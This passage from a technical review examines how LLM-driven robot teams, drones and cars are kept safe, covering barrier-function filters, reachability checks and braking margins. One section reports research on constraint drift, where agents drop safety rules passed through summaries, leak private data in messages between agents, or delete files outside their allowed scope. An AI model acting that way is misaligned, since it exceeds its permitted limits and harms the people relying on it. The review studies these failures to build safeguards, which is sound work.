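Because the check is a fixed program, we can also examine its logic. The radio range of 15 units is just long enough. Each robot moves at most 6 units per round, so two robots that start out of range cannot come within 3 units of each other before the next check.

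The last resort is less sound, because the published procedure does not check again after telling a robot to stay put. Suppose robot A is close to its goal and robot B, 7 units away, plans to move 6 units straight towards A. A has to give way. If its model fails three times to find a clear path, A stays put, but B carries on and stops 1 unit from A, well inside the safe distance. Stopping both robots would prevent this but cause more standstills.

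This did not happen in the 30 trials, where the robots always kept at least the safe distance. But because it could happen, the collision-free result still depends partly on the model finding a way round. Li and Zhou acknowledge that their method has no formal safety guarantee and suggest adding control barrier functions.

The simulation also assumed that each robot knew its exact position. Li and Zhou flew up to five small drones with GPT-5, but only as a proof of concept that did not account for the model's response time, which can exceed 10 seconds.

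It matters that the check was separate from the model. In *MACRO-LLM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents also check their plans, including in a simulated line of cooperating vehicles. Each agent proposes actions for itself and its neighbours, predicts the next few steps and revises any proposal that would break a constraint. The agents then negotiate over their differences. But the language model itself makes the prediction, so a mistake about where the vehicles will be can affect both the proposal and the check.

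### Fixed rules for resolving conflicts

In *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026) test communication more cleanly, because they switched off one type of message and changed nothing else in the team's design. In their simulation, four defenders try to stop two or four intruders from reaching a protected area within 40 seconds. All the agents use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a low-cost model.

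In the consensus team, each defender gives every task a score, which its language model can adjust within limits. These scores are bids in an auction with fixed rules that prevent two defenders from taking the same task. Defenders in the independent team score tasks the same way but exchange no auction messages, so each takes the task it scored highest. In a third team, one defender's language model acts as commander and assigns all the tasks.

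Intruders got through in 15% of runs against the consensus team, 29% against the independent team and 32% against the commander. Each team had 240 runs. The 95% confidence interval for the auction's advantage over independent choice is 6 to 22 percentage points. The auction helped most with four intruders, when duplicated effort did more harm.

Results were better when the low-cost model had less power to interfere with the auction. When Ullah and colleagues let it set the weights in the bidding formula and drop an intruder altogether, the failure rate rose by 38 percentage points. A more capable model with the same authority did about as well as the low-cost model with little authority.

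Messages also create new ways to fail. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* warns that one model can accept an error or an instruction from another and pass it on. Ullah and colleagues tested part of this risk by making one defender report false positions. The commander's failure rate rose by 12 percentage points, while the consensus team's changed by at most 5 points under any of the network faults they tried.

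The simulation still gave the language models one advantage by pausing during each call and counting it as 0.1 seconds, although a call typically took 2 seconds. Separate software kept the defenders apart, so these results measure teamwork rather than collision avoidance.

### Safe because it is slow

A group can avoid collisions by moving less, which improves its score if only collisions are counted. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two small language models, Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-14B, as drivers on a simulated motorway. The model chose to speed up, slow down, change lane or do nothing, and conventional controllers carried out the choice. Each test had a single language-model car among scripted traffic, so the tests measured how one agent copes with other vehicles, not how a group of agents behaves.

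The table compares them with a driver trained by reinforcement learning, over 100 runs on each road. A speed score of 0 means an average of 20 m/s or less, and 1 means 30 m/s or more.

| Driver | Motorway: runs without a collision (%) | Motorway: speed score | Merge: runs without a collision (%) | Merge: speed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79 | 0.64 | 73 | 0.74 |
| Gemma3-12B | 94 | 0.05 | 75 | 0.14 |
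| Qwen3-14B | 72 | 0.26 | 31 | 0.56 |

Gemma3-12B had the best safety record on the motorway, but it never changed lane and averaged only about 20.5 m/s, despite instructions to drive at around 30 m/s when safe. In one example, the time to collision was 1 second in the car's own lane and 4 seconds in the lane to the right. The instructions called for a lane change, but both models slowed down instead.

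Anvar and colleagues point out that the simulator favours slow driving, because the other cars pull ahead and leave the slow car on an almost empty road. Driving slowly helps less at a merge, where Qwen3-14B crashed in 69 of 100 runs. In real traffic there are also cars behind, and a slow car can start a braking wave like the one that formed on the ring.

Anvar and colleagues also tested a far less direct role, in which the language model scored a conventional driving agent's actions during training but was not used afterwards. With 50,000 training steps and equal weight on the language model's score and the simulator's reward, the agent trained with Gemma3-12B avoided collisions in 96% of motorway runs, with a speed score of 0.21. The agent trained with Qwen3-14B avoided them in only 57%, with a speed score of 0.73. The agents had evidently picked up much of each model's level of caution.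 Taking the language model out of the control loop removes its delays and random choices, but the agent may still learn its poor judgement of risk.

### A cautious fleet in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed how cautious decisions by individual vehicles can together obstruct traffic. Waymo's robotaxis normally treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that they can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, and a surge in these requests created a backlog. The delayed replies added to congestion on streets that were already overloaded.

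Each request may have been sensible, but the cars shared the same support staff. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute and the fleet sends 120. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes six minutes to answer. Each car now stands at the junction for longer, even though none has become less careful.

Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes several cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on. Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks. This raises the question of what a fleet should do when it loses all contact with its staff. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order,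 which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

Waymo's account of the delays does not mention language models, so the incident is evidence about fleets of cautious machines in general. It is also a reason to test any fallback on a whole fleet, including LLM-Flock's rule that a robot stays where it is when its model finds no safe move. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively.

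### When a rule stops governing the action

When agents pass instructions to one another, a safety rule can get lost. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift. The rule may still appear in the original prompt or the final report but no longer control what the agents do. In one of their examples, an agent is told not to delete files outside one folder. A summary turns this into "clean up irrelevant files", and the next agent deletes something it should have kept.

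The same could happen with robots. Suppose a hospital tells a coordinating agent that delivery carts must stay at least 2 m from patients on oxygen. The coordinator summarises this as "take care around patients", and the agent that plans the routes tells a cart to take the shortest path to bed 4. The cart follows its instruction and passes within half a metre of an oxygen cylinder, even though every agent has done roughly what it was asked and the original rule is still in the log.

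Li and colleagues list other ways a rule can fail. Permission to inspect something can grow into permission to change it, private information can leak through messages between agents, and an agent can drop a rule because it gets in the way of the task. Records can also lack the detail needed to show why an action was allowed.

Their evidence covers only part of this. They replayed 4,979 recorded runs by software agents in healthcare, finance, law and business, and looked for private information that the agents should not have disclosed:

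| Safeguard | Leaks in the final answer (% of runs) | Leaks in messages between agents (% of runs) | Leaks anywhere (% of runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Filter on the final answer | 2.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Check on every recorded message, memory entry and answer | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

This is good evidence that checking only the final answer misses most leaks. It is weaker evidence for drift, because the replay did not measure whether a rule had less effect on each successive agent. The agents might have ignored it from the start. The replay also could not show how agents would have reacted to the removal of information they relied on, and it involved no robots.

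To prevent drift, Li and colleagues propose storing each critical rule outside the conversation, in a signed record with details of where it applies and when it expires. A program would check every critical action against the current rules before allowing it. They admit that this works only if the program can predict what an action will do. Such prediction is fairly easy for a command that deletes a file, but much harder for a robot's movement.

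An assessor could measure drift in a robot team by giving a robot the same rule first in its own instructions, then through one intermediate agent, then through three, with the task and the room unchanged. If the robot's actual movements broke the rule more often as the number of intermediate agents increased, the agents would be weakening the rule as they passed it on. If violations were just as common when the robot received the rule directly, better communication between the agents would not fix the problem.

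## Adding a safety filter between the model and the motors

A safety filter enforces a minimum distance on every command just before it reaches the motors, so a careless summary passed between agents can't weaken that limit. The language model proposes where to go and how fast, but the filter has final control over the motion. LLM-Flock's geometric check sent unsafe moves back to the model, whereas a safety filter corrects them itself and doesn't depend on the model's second attempt.

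### From a safe set to a speed limit

With the 2.5 m minimum gap from the ring road, a car is in its safe set as long as h = gap − 2.5 m is not negative. A filter that acted only when h reached zero would act too late, so it limits how quickly h may shrink:

rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

The engineer chooses the rate constant k, which must be positive. When the gap is long, h is large and may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of fall. If the car always closes in as fast as the rule allows, h follows the curve h(0) × e^(−kt), which approaches zero but never reaches it. A more cautious approach leaves a longer gap, so a car that starts in the safe set stays there. If every state has an available command that satisfies the rule, h is a control barrier function. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, stresses that the engineer must show this for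 the machine's real limits rather than assume it.

The gap changes at the leader's speed minus the car's own speed v, which turns the rule into a speed limit:

v ≤ leader's speed + k × (gap − 2.5)

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem, which Du and Chan give in general form:

minimise (v − requested speed)², subject to the limit above

When there is only one speed to set, the filter uses the requested speed or the limit, whichever is lower. For a robot with several motors, it solves for several numbers at once by the same principle.

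On the ring road, an agent might ask for 8.83 m/s, which is 0.5 m/s above the target, with a gap of 5.95 m. With k = 0.5 per second, the car may go 0.5 × 3.45 = 1.73 m/s faster than its leader:

| Leader's speed (m/s) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Requested speed (m/s) | Speed after the filter (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 6.73 | 8.83 | 6.73 |
| 8.33 | 10.06 | 8.83 | 8.83 |

This calculation does not use the model's reasoning, so the result is the same whether the model wrote that the gap was comfortable or that the road was clear.

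If the leader stays at 5 m/s and the agent keeps commanding 8.83 m/s, the limit falls as the gap closes. After 2 s the gap is 3.77 m and the limit is 5.63 m/s. After 5 s the gap is 2.78 m and the limit is 5.14 m/s, so the car has slowed almost to the leader's speed. This assumes the car reaches each permitted speed instantly, which no real car can do.

Kim describes the choice of k as a trade-off. With k = 0.1, the speed limit behind the slow leader would be 5.35 m/s, and the car would close the gap much more slowly than it safely could. With k = 2, the filter would not act until the gap was 4.4 m, and the car would then have to brake at 7.7 m/s², which is an emergency stop.

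The same filter would have allowed car 3's poor decision in Qi and Guan's simulation. The car was 5.01 m behind a leader travelling at 8.0 m/s, so the filter would have limited it to 9.26 m/s, and its commanded speed was only 8.8 m/s. That speed was safe for the gap, even though it was faster than the car ahead, which was slowing down. Preventing traffic waves would require a separate constraint.

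### Sharing one limit between two robots

On a road, the car behind can take full responsibility for the gap. Robots on an open floor can approach each other from any direction, so the limit has to apply to the speed at which the two close in on each other:

closing speed ≤ k × (distance − minimum distance)

For example, suppose two robots face each other 4 m apart, with a minimum distance of 1 m and k = 0.5 per second. They may approach each other at a combined speed of up to 1.5 m/s. A central computer that receives both requests can divide this allowance between them in any proportion. If one robot is parked, the other can approach at the full 1.5 m/s.

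Without a central computer, each robot can use a fixed share of the allowed closing speed, such as half. Each may then approach at up to 0.75 m/s, which keeps the total within 1.5 m/s whatever commands the models output. A robot approaching a parked one is still held to 0.75 m/s, though it could safely go faster. The shares can also be unequal, with less for a heavy cart and more for a nimble one, as long as they total no more than 1.5 m/s. If each robot's filter allows the full 1.5 m/s, the two can close at 3 m/s, twice the safe limit.

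People do not run safety filters, so a robot near a person has to make all the speed adjustments needed to avoid a collision. Suppose someone walks towards the robot at 1 m/s. At 4 m apart, the filter lets the gap close at up to 1.5 m/s, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. At 2.5 m, the limit falls to 0.75 m/s, and the robot has to back away at 0.25 m/s or faster. Kim points out that moving obstacles change the safe set in ways the robot cannot control. The guarantee therefore needs an assumption about them, such as a maximum walking speed.

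A team needs one constraint for every pair of robots, or 19,900 constraints for 200 robots. The filter can skip pairs that are too far apart to meet before the next check. Each robot then searches for the command closest to the model's that satisfies its remaining constraints. Such a command always exists if every robot is filtered, has a fixed share of the allowance in each constraint, and can stop immediately, because a robot that stands still uses none of its share.

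### Robots that are safe but stuck

A safety filter sometimes allows a robot only to stand still or undo its progress. When two delivery robots meet in a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other, each robot's model commands it to go forward, but the filters slow both robots until they stop about a metre apart. The robots then remain deadlocked, even though they satisfy every constraint.

Robots can get stuck even in open space. The filter changes each command as little as possible, so it slows a robot that is heading straight for another but does not steer it round. Two robots that are slightly out of line can usually slide past each other, but in a crowd the constraints can block every useful direction at once.

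To break a deadlock, one robot has to move away from its goal, and which one should move may depend on what the robots are carrying. A language model could reasonably make this choice, and Du and Chan cite a system that uses one to resolve deadlocks between robots. With the filter still running, a bad choice delays the robots but does not cause a collision. The approach is useful only if the choice ends the deadlock, so tests of a filtered team need to count completed tasks as well as collisions.

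### Checking everywhere the robot could go

A control barrier function limits the command at the present moment. Reachability analysis looks further ahead by computing every state the machine could be in over the next few steps. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, apply it to a robot that takes its speed and turning commands from GPT-4o:

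1. Before use, the researchers record 600 steps of the robot's commands and movements in an empty space.
2. During the task, GPT-4o writes a plan of three commands.
3. For each step of the plan, a program uses the recordings to compute a region that must contain the robot, with a margin for noise and for gaps in the data.
4. If a region overlaps an obstacle, the program adjusts the commands to move the two apart, then checks again.
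5. If it finds no safe plan in time, the robot continues with its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop.

The proof that the robot stays safe works by induction. The robot starts in a safe place where it can stay. At each later step it already has a safe plan that ends with the robot at rest, and it replaces that plan only with one that has passed the check. The proof therefore holds whatever plan GPT-4o writes. The theorem covers one robot among static obstacles, and it assumes that the robot senses every obstacle, that it can brake within a known number of steps and that noise is bounded.

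Hafez and colleagues tested the method on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and on a real model car. They report no collisions for the TurtleBot3 in any of six combinations of obstacle count and plan length, but they don't say how many runs this covers. The check took from 0.04 s with three obstacles and a three-step plan to 0.22 s with five obstacles and a ten-step plan. Limits on access to GPT-4o slowed planning more than the check did, allowing at most 1.5 plans a second. With this method the robot could pass within 0.1 m of obstacles, whereas a filter that looked only one step ahead had to keep it 0.5 m away.

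The paper reports no rate of task success. GPT-4o was sensitive to the wording of its prompt and sometimes failed to produce a workable plan. The theorem does not rule out such failures, because a robot that never leaves its starting point still satisfies it.

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SanDRA*, apply reachability analysis to a car in traffic. The language model ranks pairs of actions, such as slowing down while keeping to the lane, instead of writing commands. A program translates each pair into temporal logic and adds formal versions of the traffic rules. It computes which states the car could still reach while following the actions and rules and avoiding the predicted positions of other vehicles. If no states remain at some point in the planning period, the program rejects the pair and tries the next. If every pair fails, or the model does not answer in time, the car follows a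 fail-safe trajectory.

Computing the exact set of reachable states is usually infeasible, so the program computes a slightly larger set that contains it. If this larger set is empty, the action is impossible, but a non-empty set does not prove that a safe path exists, because all of its states may lie in the added margin. The guarantee must therefore come from the trajectory that a planner finds inside the set and the fail-safe trajectory that backs it up.

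Lin and colleagues also state that the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurately the system predicts other traffic. They ran simulations with two kinds of prediction. One uses each vehicle's most likely movement, so the proof may not apply if a driver does something unlikely. The other uses a set of possible movements, which gives a stronger guarantee but leaves the car less room.

### Correcting the paths of a drone swarm

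Both of these proofs concern one machine. In *SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 designs dances to music for a swarm of drones. It either lists positions for every drone on the beat or combines ready-made movements such as a spiral or a wave. A separate optimisation for each drone then searches for a smooth path that reaches the assigned positions on time, respects limits on speed and thrust, and stays outside an ellipsoid around each neighbour to avoid collisions and downwash.

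The filter removed the collisions that occurred in the unfiltered dances. It moved the drones 8.49 cm on average when GPT-4 used ready-made movements and 23.02 cm when GPT-4 listed positions. Computing time rose from 2.9 ms per drone with 10 drones to 23.1 ms with 200. Processing 200 drones one after another would take 4.6 s, far longer than the eighth of a second between updates, so a swarm of that size needs parallel computing or paths computed in advance.

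The filter could not make every design work. When the model listed positions, it produced a usable dance about half the time with 10 drones, less than 20% of the time with 50, and never with the largest swarms. When it used ready-made movements and had up to two attempts at correction, it succeeded between 85% and 100% of the time.

Schuck and colleagues offer no theorem, and their equations suggest two reasons why one would be hard to prove. Each drone avoids the positions its neighbours predicted one update earlier, but the neighbours are also replanning, so two drones could move into the same space. The optimisation also requires each drone to be in its assigned place on the beat. If GPT-4 assigns two drones places that are too close together, the constraints contradict each other and the optimisation has no exact solution.

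For real flights with up to 20 drones, the researchers computed all the paths beforehand, partly to ensure that the optimisation would converge. This may also help safety, because a program can check a finished dance for collisions before take-off. The remaining uncertainty is how closely the drones follow their paths. In these flights, the average error was 4.8 cm.

### Pushing drones apart

*SkySim* (Shibu, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler method, an artificial potential field. A Gemini model turns an order such as "form a circle" into a goal position for each drone. Twenty times a second, a program adds up two kinds of velocity:

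pull = 1.0 × distance to the goal

push = 2.0 × (0.8 m − distance to the neighbour), for each neighbour closer than 0.8 m

The filter then caps the resulting speed at 0.5 m/s. In simulations with 3, 10 and 30 drones there were no collisions, even when ten drones headed for the same point or swapped places across a circle. Drones did come within 0.8 m of each other, the distance at which the filter starts pushing them apart. The Gemini model took about 50 s to plan for 30 drones, and sometimes more than 100 s, but the filter kept working during planning.

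Shibu and colleagues call the push a hard safety constraint, but the pull towards a goal can exceed it. Suppose drone A is 3 m from its goal and a faulty drone B hovers directly between them. The pull on A is 3 m/s, while the push from B cannot exceed 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6 m/s, even at zero distance, so the sum still points at B. The cap slows the approach but does not stop it. In a crowd, the pushes from several neighbours add up, which may be why the tests went well. A barrier condition avoids this problem because it reduces the permitted closing speed to zero at the minimum distance, however far away the goal is.

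Kim notes that potential fields can protect idealised robots without inertia if the push grows without limit near an obstacle. *SkySim*'s push has a limit, and real drones have inertia. The simulation also gave every drone perfect position data. Shibu and colleagues themselves warn that drones can get trapped where the pull and the pushes cancel out, another form of deadlock.

### Choosing the safest predicted future

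In *Reason–Imagine–Act* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system for simulated driving, the language model DeepSeek V3.2 picks a type of action, such as slowing down. A second network, trained to predict traffic, simulates the next second for several versions of that action, such as gentle, normal and hard braking. A version gets 100 penalty points if it brings the car within 3 m of another road user, and fewer if it brings the car within 8 m or makes it drift sideways. The car carries out the version with the fewest points, unless a fixed rule triggers emergency braking.

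These are the results from 1,000 drives in CARLA. The Traffic Manager is CARLA's built-in driver, and MADA is an earlier language-model driver:

| Driver | Route completed (%) | Reached the goal (%) | Drives with a collision (%) | Hard-braking events per route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with predictions | 80.05 | 51.10 | 0.20 | 24.58 |
| Language model without predictions | 61.21 | 30.20 | 0.40 | 207.41 |
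| Traffic Manager | 46.47 | 13.40 | 16.00 | 33.80 |
| MADA | 21.88 | 22.40 | 53.00 | 289.40 |

The predictions clearly helped the car make progress and drive more smoothly, but they may not have made it safer. The number of drives with collisions fell from four to two, which could easily be chance, and stop-sign violations rose from 0.01 to 0.09 per route.

This design comes with no proof of safety. The predicted positions were off by 0.85 m on average after one second, and the score includes no margin guaranteed to cover this error. One second is also short because a car at 60 km/h takes about 2 s to stop, even braking at 8 m/s², so a prediction can look safe when a crash is already unavoidable. Hafez and colleagues avoid this problem by accepting only plans that end in a stop. Kim calls systems that treat safety as a penalty "safety-informed", because other goals can outweigh the penalty.

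### How much of this amounts to a guarantee

Du and Chan turn the pattern they found, of weaker guarantees with tighter coupling, into three classes:

| Role of the language model | What remains guaranteed | Usual safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code or plans in advance | Strong guarantees from conventional verification | Verification before use |
| Adjusts a conventional controller during use | Stability of the inner control loop | Safety filter |
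| Plans or acts directly | Little beyond test results | Runtime checks and statistical limits on the model's errors |

For systems of several machines, they make a stronger claim. They describe a language model with an explicit certified safety filter as the only pattern with a real safety guarantee today, and they give *SwarmGPT* and *SkySim* among their examples. The claim does not extend to single machines, where the proofs are better:

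| System | What the published argument proves | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hafez and colleagues | One robot never hits a static obstacle, under the stated assumptions | Simulated robot and real model car |
| Lin and colleagues | One car's manoeuvre is safe, if the traffic predictions hold | Driving simulations |
| Schuck and colleagues | No theorem, though separation is a constraint in the optimisation | 200 simulated drones, 20 real ones |
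| Shibu and colleagues | Nothing | 30 simulated drones |
| Sun and colleagues | Nothing | 1,000 simulated drives |

The claim is right about the architecture, because a proof needs a component whose behaviour engineers can calculate, and they can do that for a separate filter but not for a language model. But these two examples don't support the word "certified". *SkySim*'s field can fail, according to its own formula. *SwarmGPT* has a much stronger case, but its real flights used paths computed in advance, so they are closer to the first row of Du and Chan's classification than to a filter that works during flight.

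A team of robots could be proven safe from collisions if every robot enforced the pairwise limit on closing speed and could obey the resulting command. Neither *SwarmGPT* nor *SkySim* uses that condition, and the proof would not cover the stability of the group.

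## Checking what the safety filter does and does not guarantee

A proof that a safety filter works assumes that the machine can carry out every command the filter issues, and it covers only the property the filter enforces, such as a minimum gap. The ring-road study is a small test of how much these limits matter. Qi and Guan ran the same fleet with its safety layer at full strength and then with weaker versions.

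### Weakening the safety layer on the ring road

The collision counts appear only in the study's supplement. Each row is one run with 22 language-model cars:

| Safety layer | Collisions | Speed variation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0 | 2.11 |
| Softer | 84 | 1.98 |
| Minimal | 7,848 | 3.00 |

The full layer stopped the crashes but not the waves. Qi and Guan do not explain how they counted collisions, so it is less clear how much worse the softer layer was. They count dangerous approaches once per car for every 0.1 s step. If they counted collisions the same way, the 84 collisions could be a single pair of cars overlapping for 8.4 s, while the 7,848 collisions would be about 12% of the car-steps in the run.

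Qi and Guan also claim that the safety layer amplifies the agents' small differences into waves. If so, weakening the layer should make speeds vary less. Speed variation fell by 6% with the softer layer, but ordinary runs differ by that much, and it rose by 42% with the minimal layer. The ablation doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't refute it either, because cars that keep driving through each other are a poor model of traffic and the supplement doesn't list which parts each version removed. Elsewhere, Qi and Guan expect the waves to survive changes to the layer because the waves originate in the language model's behaviour. Several runs with one part of the layer switched off at a time would be more informative.

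The zero in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulator has a last resort that sets a car's speed to 0.5 m/s when its gap falls below 0.2 m. A car travelling at 5 m/s would lose 4.5 m/s in a single step, a deceleration of 45 m/s², while the layer's limit for emergency braking is 8 m/s². Even this rule can fail. A car 0.25 m behind the next one and closing at 3 m/s will overlap it one step later, before the rule applies.

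The cars never collided, but this does not show that they stayed in the safe set. They still came within 2.5 m of each other, and these dangerous approaches were about 2.6 times as common with six agents, when every run jammed, as with five.

### Candidate and valid barrier functions

Kim argues that many published safety proofs are circular. They assume that a suitable command always exists, then conclude that the machine is safe. To expose the gap, Kim separates two kinds of barrier function:

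- A **candidate** is any smooth function h that is zero or positive only in states that meet the safety requirement.
- A **valid** barrier function also has, for every state where h ≥ 0, a command within the machine's real limits that keeps h from falling too fast.

Kim's extreme example is an object that touches a wall while moving towards it at the speed of light, with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s². Its distance from the wall is zero, so a candidate based on distance counts the state as safe, though no command can prevent the crash.

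The car filter, with h = gap − 2.5 m, has a milder version of this problem. It limits speed as though the car could change speed instantly. With a gap of 5.95 m behind a leader at 5 m/s, the limit was 6.73 m/s. A car travelling at 8.33 m/s would have to slow by 1.6 m/s to comply, and doing so within 0.1 s takes 16 m/s² of braking, twice the 8 m/s² available. No command can satisfy the condition in time, so for a car with limited braking this h is only a candidate.

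The car in this example can still avoid a collision. Braking at 8 m/s², it would match the leader's speed after closing 0.7 m, and at 2.5 m/s² after closing 2.2 m. In both cases, more than 2.5 m would remain. But the barrier proof no longer guarantees this, and small changes matter. A half-second delay would use up another 1.7 m, and with braking at 2.5 m/s² the gap would shrink to 2.1 m.

To make the function valid, the engineer has to include braking distance in it. For an object approaching a fixed wall, Kim gives the condition

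distance ≥ speed² / (2 × maximum deceleration)

At 8.33 m/s and 8 m/s², this is 4.3 m. A car following another needs a similar condition that accounts for both cars' brakes.

### Whether the brakes can stop the car in time

Suppose two cars are travelling at 8.33 m/s with a gap of 5.95 m when the leader brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s². The follower starts braking 0.5 s later. Then

final gap = starting gap + leader's braking distance − distance covered during the delay − follower's braking distance

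The table applies this to the three braking limits in the ring study's safety layer, which are 2.5 m/s² in normal driving and 5 or 8 m/s² when a gap is closing quickly. The last two columns show what it would take to end with a gap of 2.5 m:

| Follower's braking (m/s²) | Follower's stopping distance, with delay (m) | Outcome | Starting gap needed (m) | Cars that fit on the ring at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
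| 8 | 8.5 | Stops 1.8 m behind the leader | 6.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 11.1 | Hits the leader at 2.9 m/s | 9.3 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 18.0 | Hits the leader at 6.2 m/s | 16.2 | 11 |

Even with equal brakes, the follower ends up closer than the 2.5 m limit allows. So no filter could guarantee that limit for 22 cars at 30 km/h on a 230 m ring with this delay, however well the agents reasoned. The cars would have to slow to 6.9 m/s with the strongest brakes, or to 3.5 m/s if followers could brake at only 2.5 m/s². These calculations hold each braking limit fixed, whereas the ring study's layer would have switched to harder braking as the gap closed.

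The dangerous combination is a vehicle with weak brakes behind one with strong brakes, such as a loaded truck behind a car. Trakas, Bechlioulis and Berger (2026), in *Safe Platooning under Input Constraints with Link-Wise Velocity String Stability*, designed a controller for lines of vehicles whose brakes and engines differ. It adds a safety margin whenever a vehicle is faster than the one ahead:

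margin = (own speed² − speed of vehicle ahead²) / (2 × guaranteed deceleration)

The guaranteed deceleration is the deceleration from the weakest brakes in the fleet, minus the effects of the steepest slope and the largest disturbance, such as a gust of wind. If the brakes provide 0.8 g, and the slope and the disturbance each subtract 0.05 g, the guaranteed deceleration is 0.7 g, or 6.9 m/s². A car at 8.33 m/s behind one at 5 m/s then needs a margin of 3.2 m. If the slope and the disturbance together can cancel out the brakes, the vehicle has no guaranteed stopping distance.

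Trakas and colleagues prove that their vehicles never collide or exceed their braking or engine limits, under stated conditions on the vehicles, the settings and the starting state. They also warn that capping the output of a controller designed without such limits can invalidate its safety proof. For example, the proof for a safety layer may no longer hold if the layer computes a command of 16 m/s² and then cuts it to 8 m/s².

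### Demonstrations on machines that are safe anyway

A machine with no momentum can perform well in a demonstration even if its barrier function is invalid. Kim calls a system passively safe if it stays in the safe set when it receives no command. An idealised robot whose commands set its velocity directly is passively safe among fixed obstacles, because it stops as soon as the command is zero.

Kim simulated robots among ten round obstacles in a 10 m square, with 100 random trials for each setting. One controller used a barrier filter, and the other used a naive rule that only required the next predicted position to be free of obstacles. Neither controller had any collisions in the trials with the idealised robot or a simplified robot arm.

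With a robot that has inertia and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², the naive rule led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials. The barrier filter's results depended on its gain, which, like k in the car filter, sets how fast the robot may approach an obstacle:

| Gain | Trials with a collision, top speed 1 m/s (%) | Top speed 3 m/s (%) | Top speed 5 m/s (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
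| 3 | 0 | 33 | 30 |
| 4 | 17 | 68 | 60 |
| 5 | 50 | 82 | 74 |

At the higher gains, the filter's optimisation had no solution in up to 8% of trials. Kim points out that the absence of collisions at the gentler settings does not prove that those settings are valid. Zero collisions in 100 trials is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%.

Many results for robot teams come from simulated robots without momentum. In LLM-Flock, a simulated robot stops instantly when ordered to stay put, so the paper's 30 trials without a collision are little evidence that a heavy cart on a smooth floor would be safe. An assessor can spot this problem by checking whether the simulated robot stops instantly when its command drops to zero at full speed.

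Moving obstacles are hard to avoid even for a robot without momentum. Kim also trained an idealised robot to cross a crowd of 20 moving obstacles and tested it in 500 runs per condition. It collided in 19.4% of runs without a filter and 10.8% with one. When training included a penalty for breaking the barrier condition, these rates fell to 15.6% and 9.8%. The filter clearly reduced collisions, but they still happened in about one run in ten. Kim suggests that limits for several obstacles can conflict, and that the filter's calculations are only approximate because it updates every 0.1 s.

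### Errors in what the filter measures

The car filter needs the gap and the leader's speed, and both measurements have errors. Suppose the car overestimates the gap by 0.3 m and the leader's speed by 0.5 m/s, while its agent keeps asking to go faster. The car will settle at a true gap of

2.5 − gap error − speed error / k

With k = 0.5, the gap is 1.2 m, less than half the intended minimum, and with k = 2 it is 1.95 m. With k = 0.1, which looked like the most cautious setting, the calculated gap is negative, meaning the car hits its leader. A low k makes the filter react too weakly to a shrinking gap to make up for the wrong speed.

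The standard remedy is to subtract the largest possible errors before calculating the limit:

v ≤ (measured leader's speed − 0.5) + k × (measured gap − 0.3 − 2.5)

This restores the minimum gap for a car that can obey the limit immediately, as long as the errors stay within those bounds. If a car cannot measure the leader's speed, Trakas and colleagues suggest assuming that the leader is stationary. In the example above, that raises the braking margin from 3.2 m to 5.1 m. The margin also has to allow for the time between checks, since a gap closing at 3.3 m/s shrinks by 0.33 m in 0.1 s.

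None of the filter's inputs should come from the language model it is supposed to protect against. In the ring study some do, so an agent's bad decision can weaken the override meant to correct it. When a gap falls below 2.5 m and is still shrinking, the safety layer uses the Intelligent Driver Model to calculate how hard to brake, with settings the agent may have changed. Each agent can also request a desired gap up to 1 m shorter.

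### What a minimum gap does to a wave

Suppose every car in a line is constantly at the filter's limit, so that each drives at the leader's speed plus k × (gap − 2.5). If the cars respond instantly, a small slowdown passes down the line without growing or shrinking. If each car responds after a delay of τ seconds, every car multiplies the slowdown by

√[(w² + k²) / (w² + k² − 2 × k × w × sin(w × τ))]

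where w is 2π divided by the period of the wave. With k = 0.5, a delay of 0.5 s and the 22 s cycle seen on the ring, the factor is 1.07. That seems harmless, but 22 cars in a row would make the slowdown about four times as large.

Real cars are not always at the limit, and when they have room to spare, the filter does nothing and the agents' own responses determine whether waves grow. The calculation still makes it plausible that a safety layer can amplify waves, although the ablation did not show that Qi and Guan's layer did.

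*Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety* (Zhao, Molnar and Yu, 2024) uses separate components for smoothness and safety, because the gentle braking that keeps traffic smooth also raises the risk of a collision. Two automated cars, with human drivers between them, share their positions and speeds. For each automated car, a controller designed to damp traffic waves calculates an acceleration, and a barrier filter changes it only when it would be unsafe. In the paper's simulations, this arrangement stabilised the traffic while the filters kept it safe. Damping alone would not be enough, because a line of vehicles can reduce small disturbances and still crash when the leader brakes hard, as Trakas and colleagues note.

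### One car that absorbs the waves

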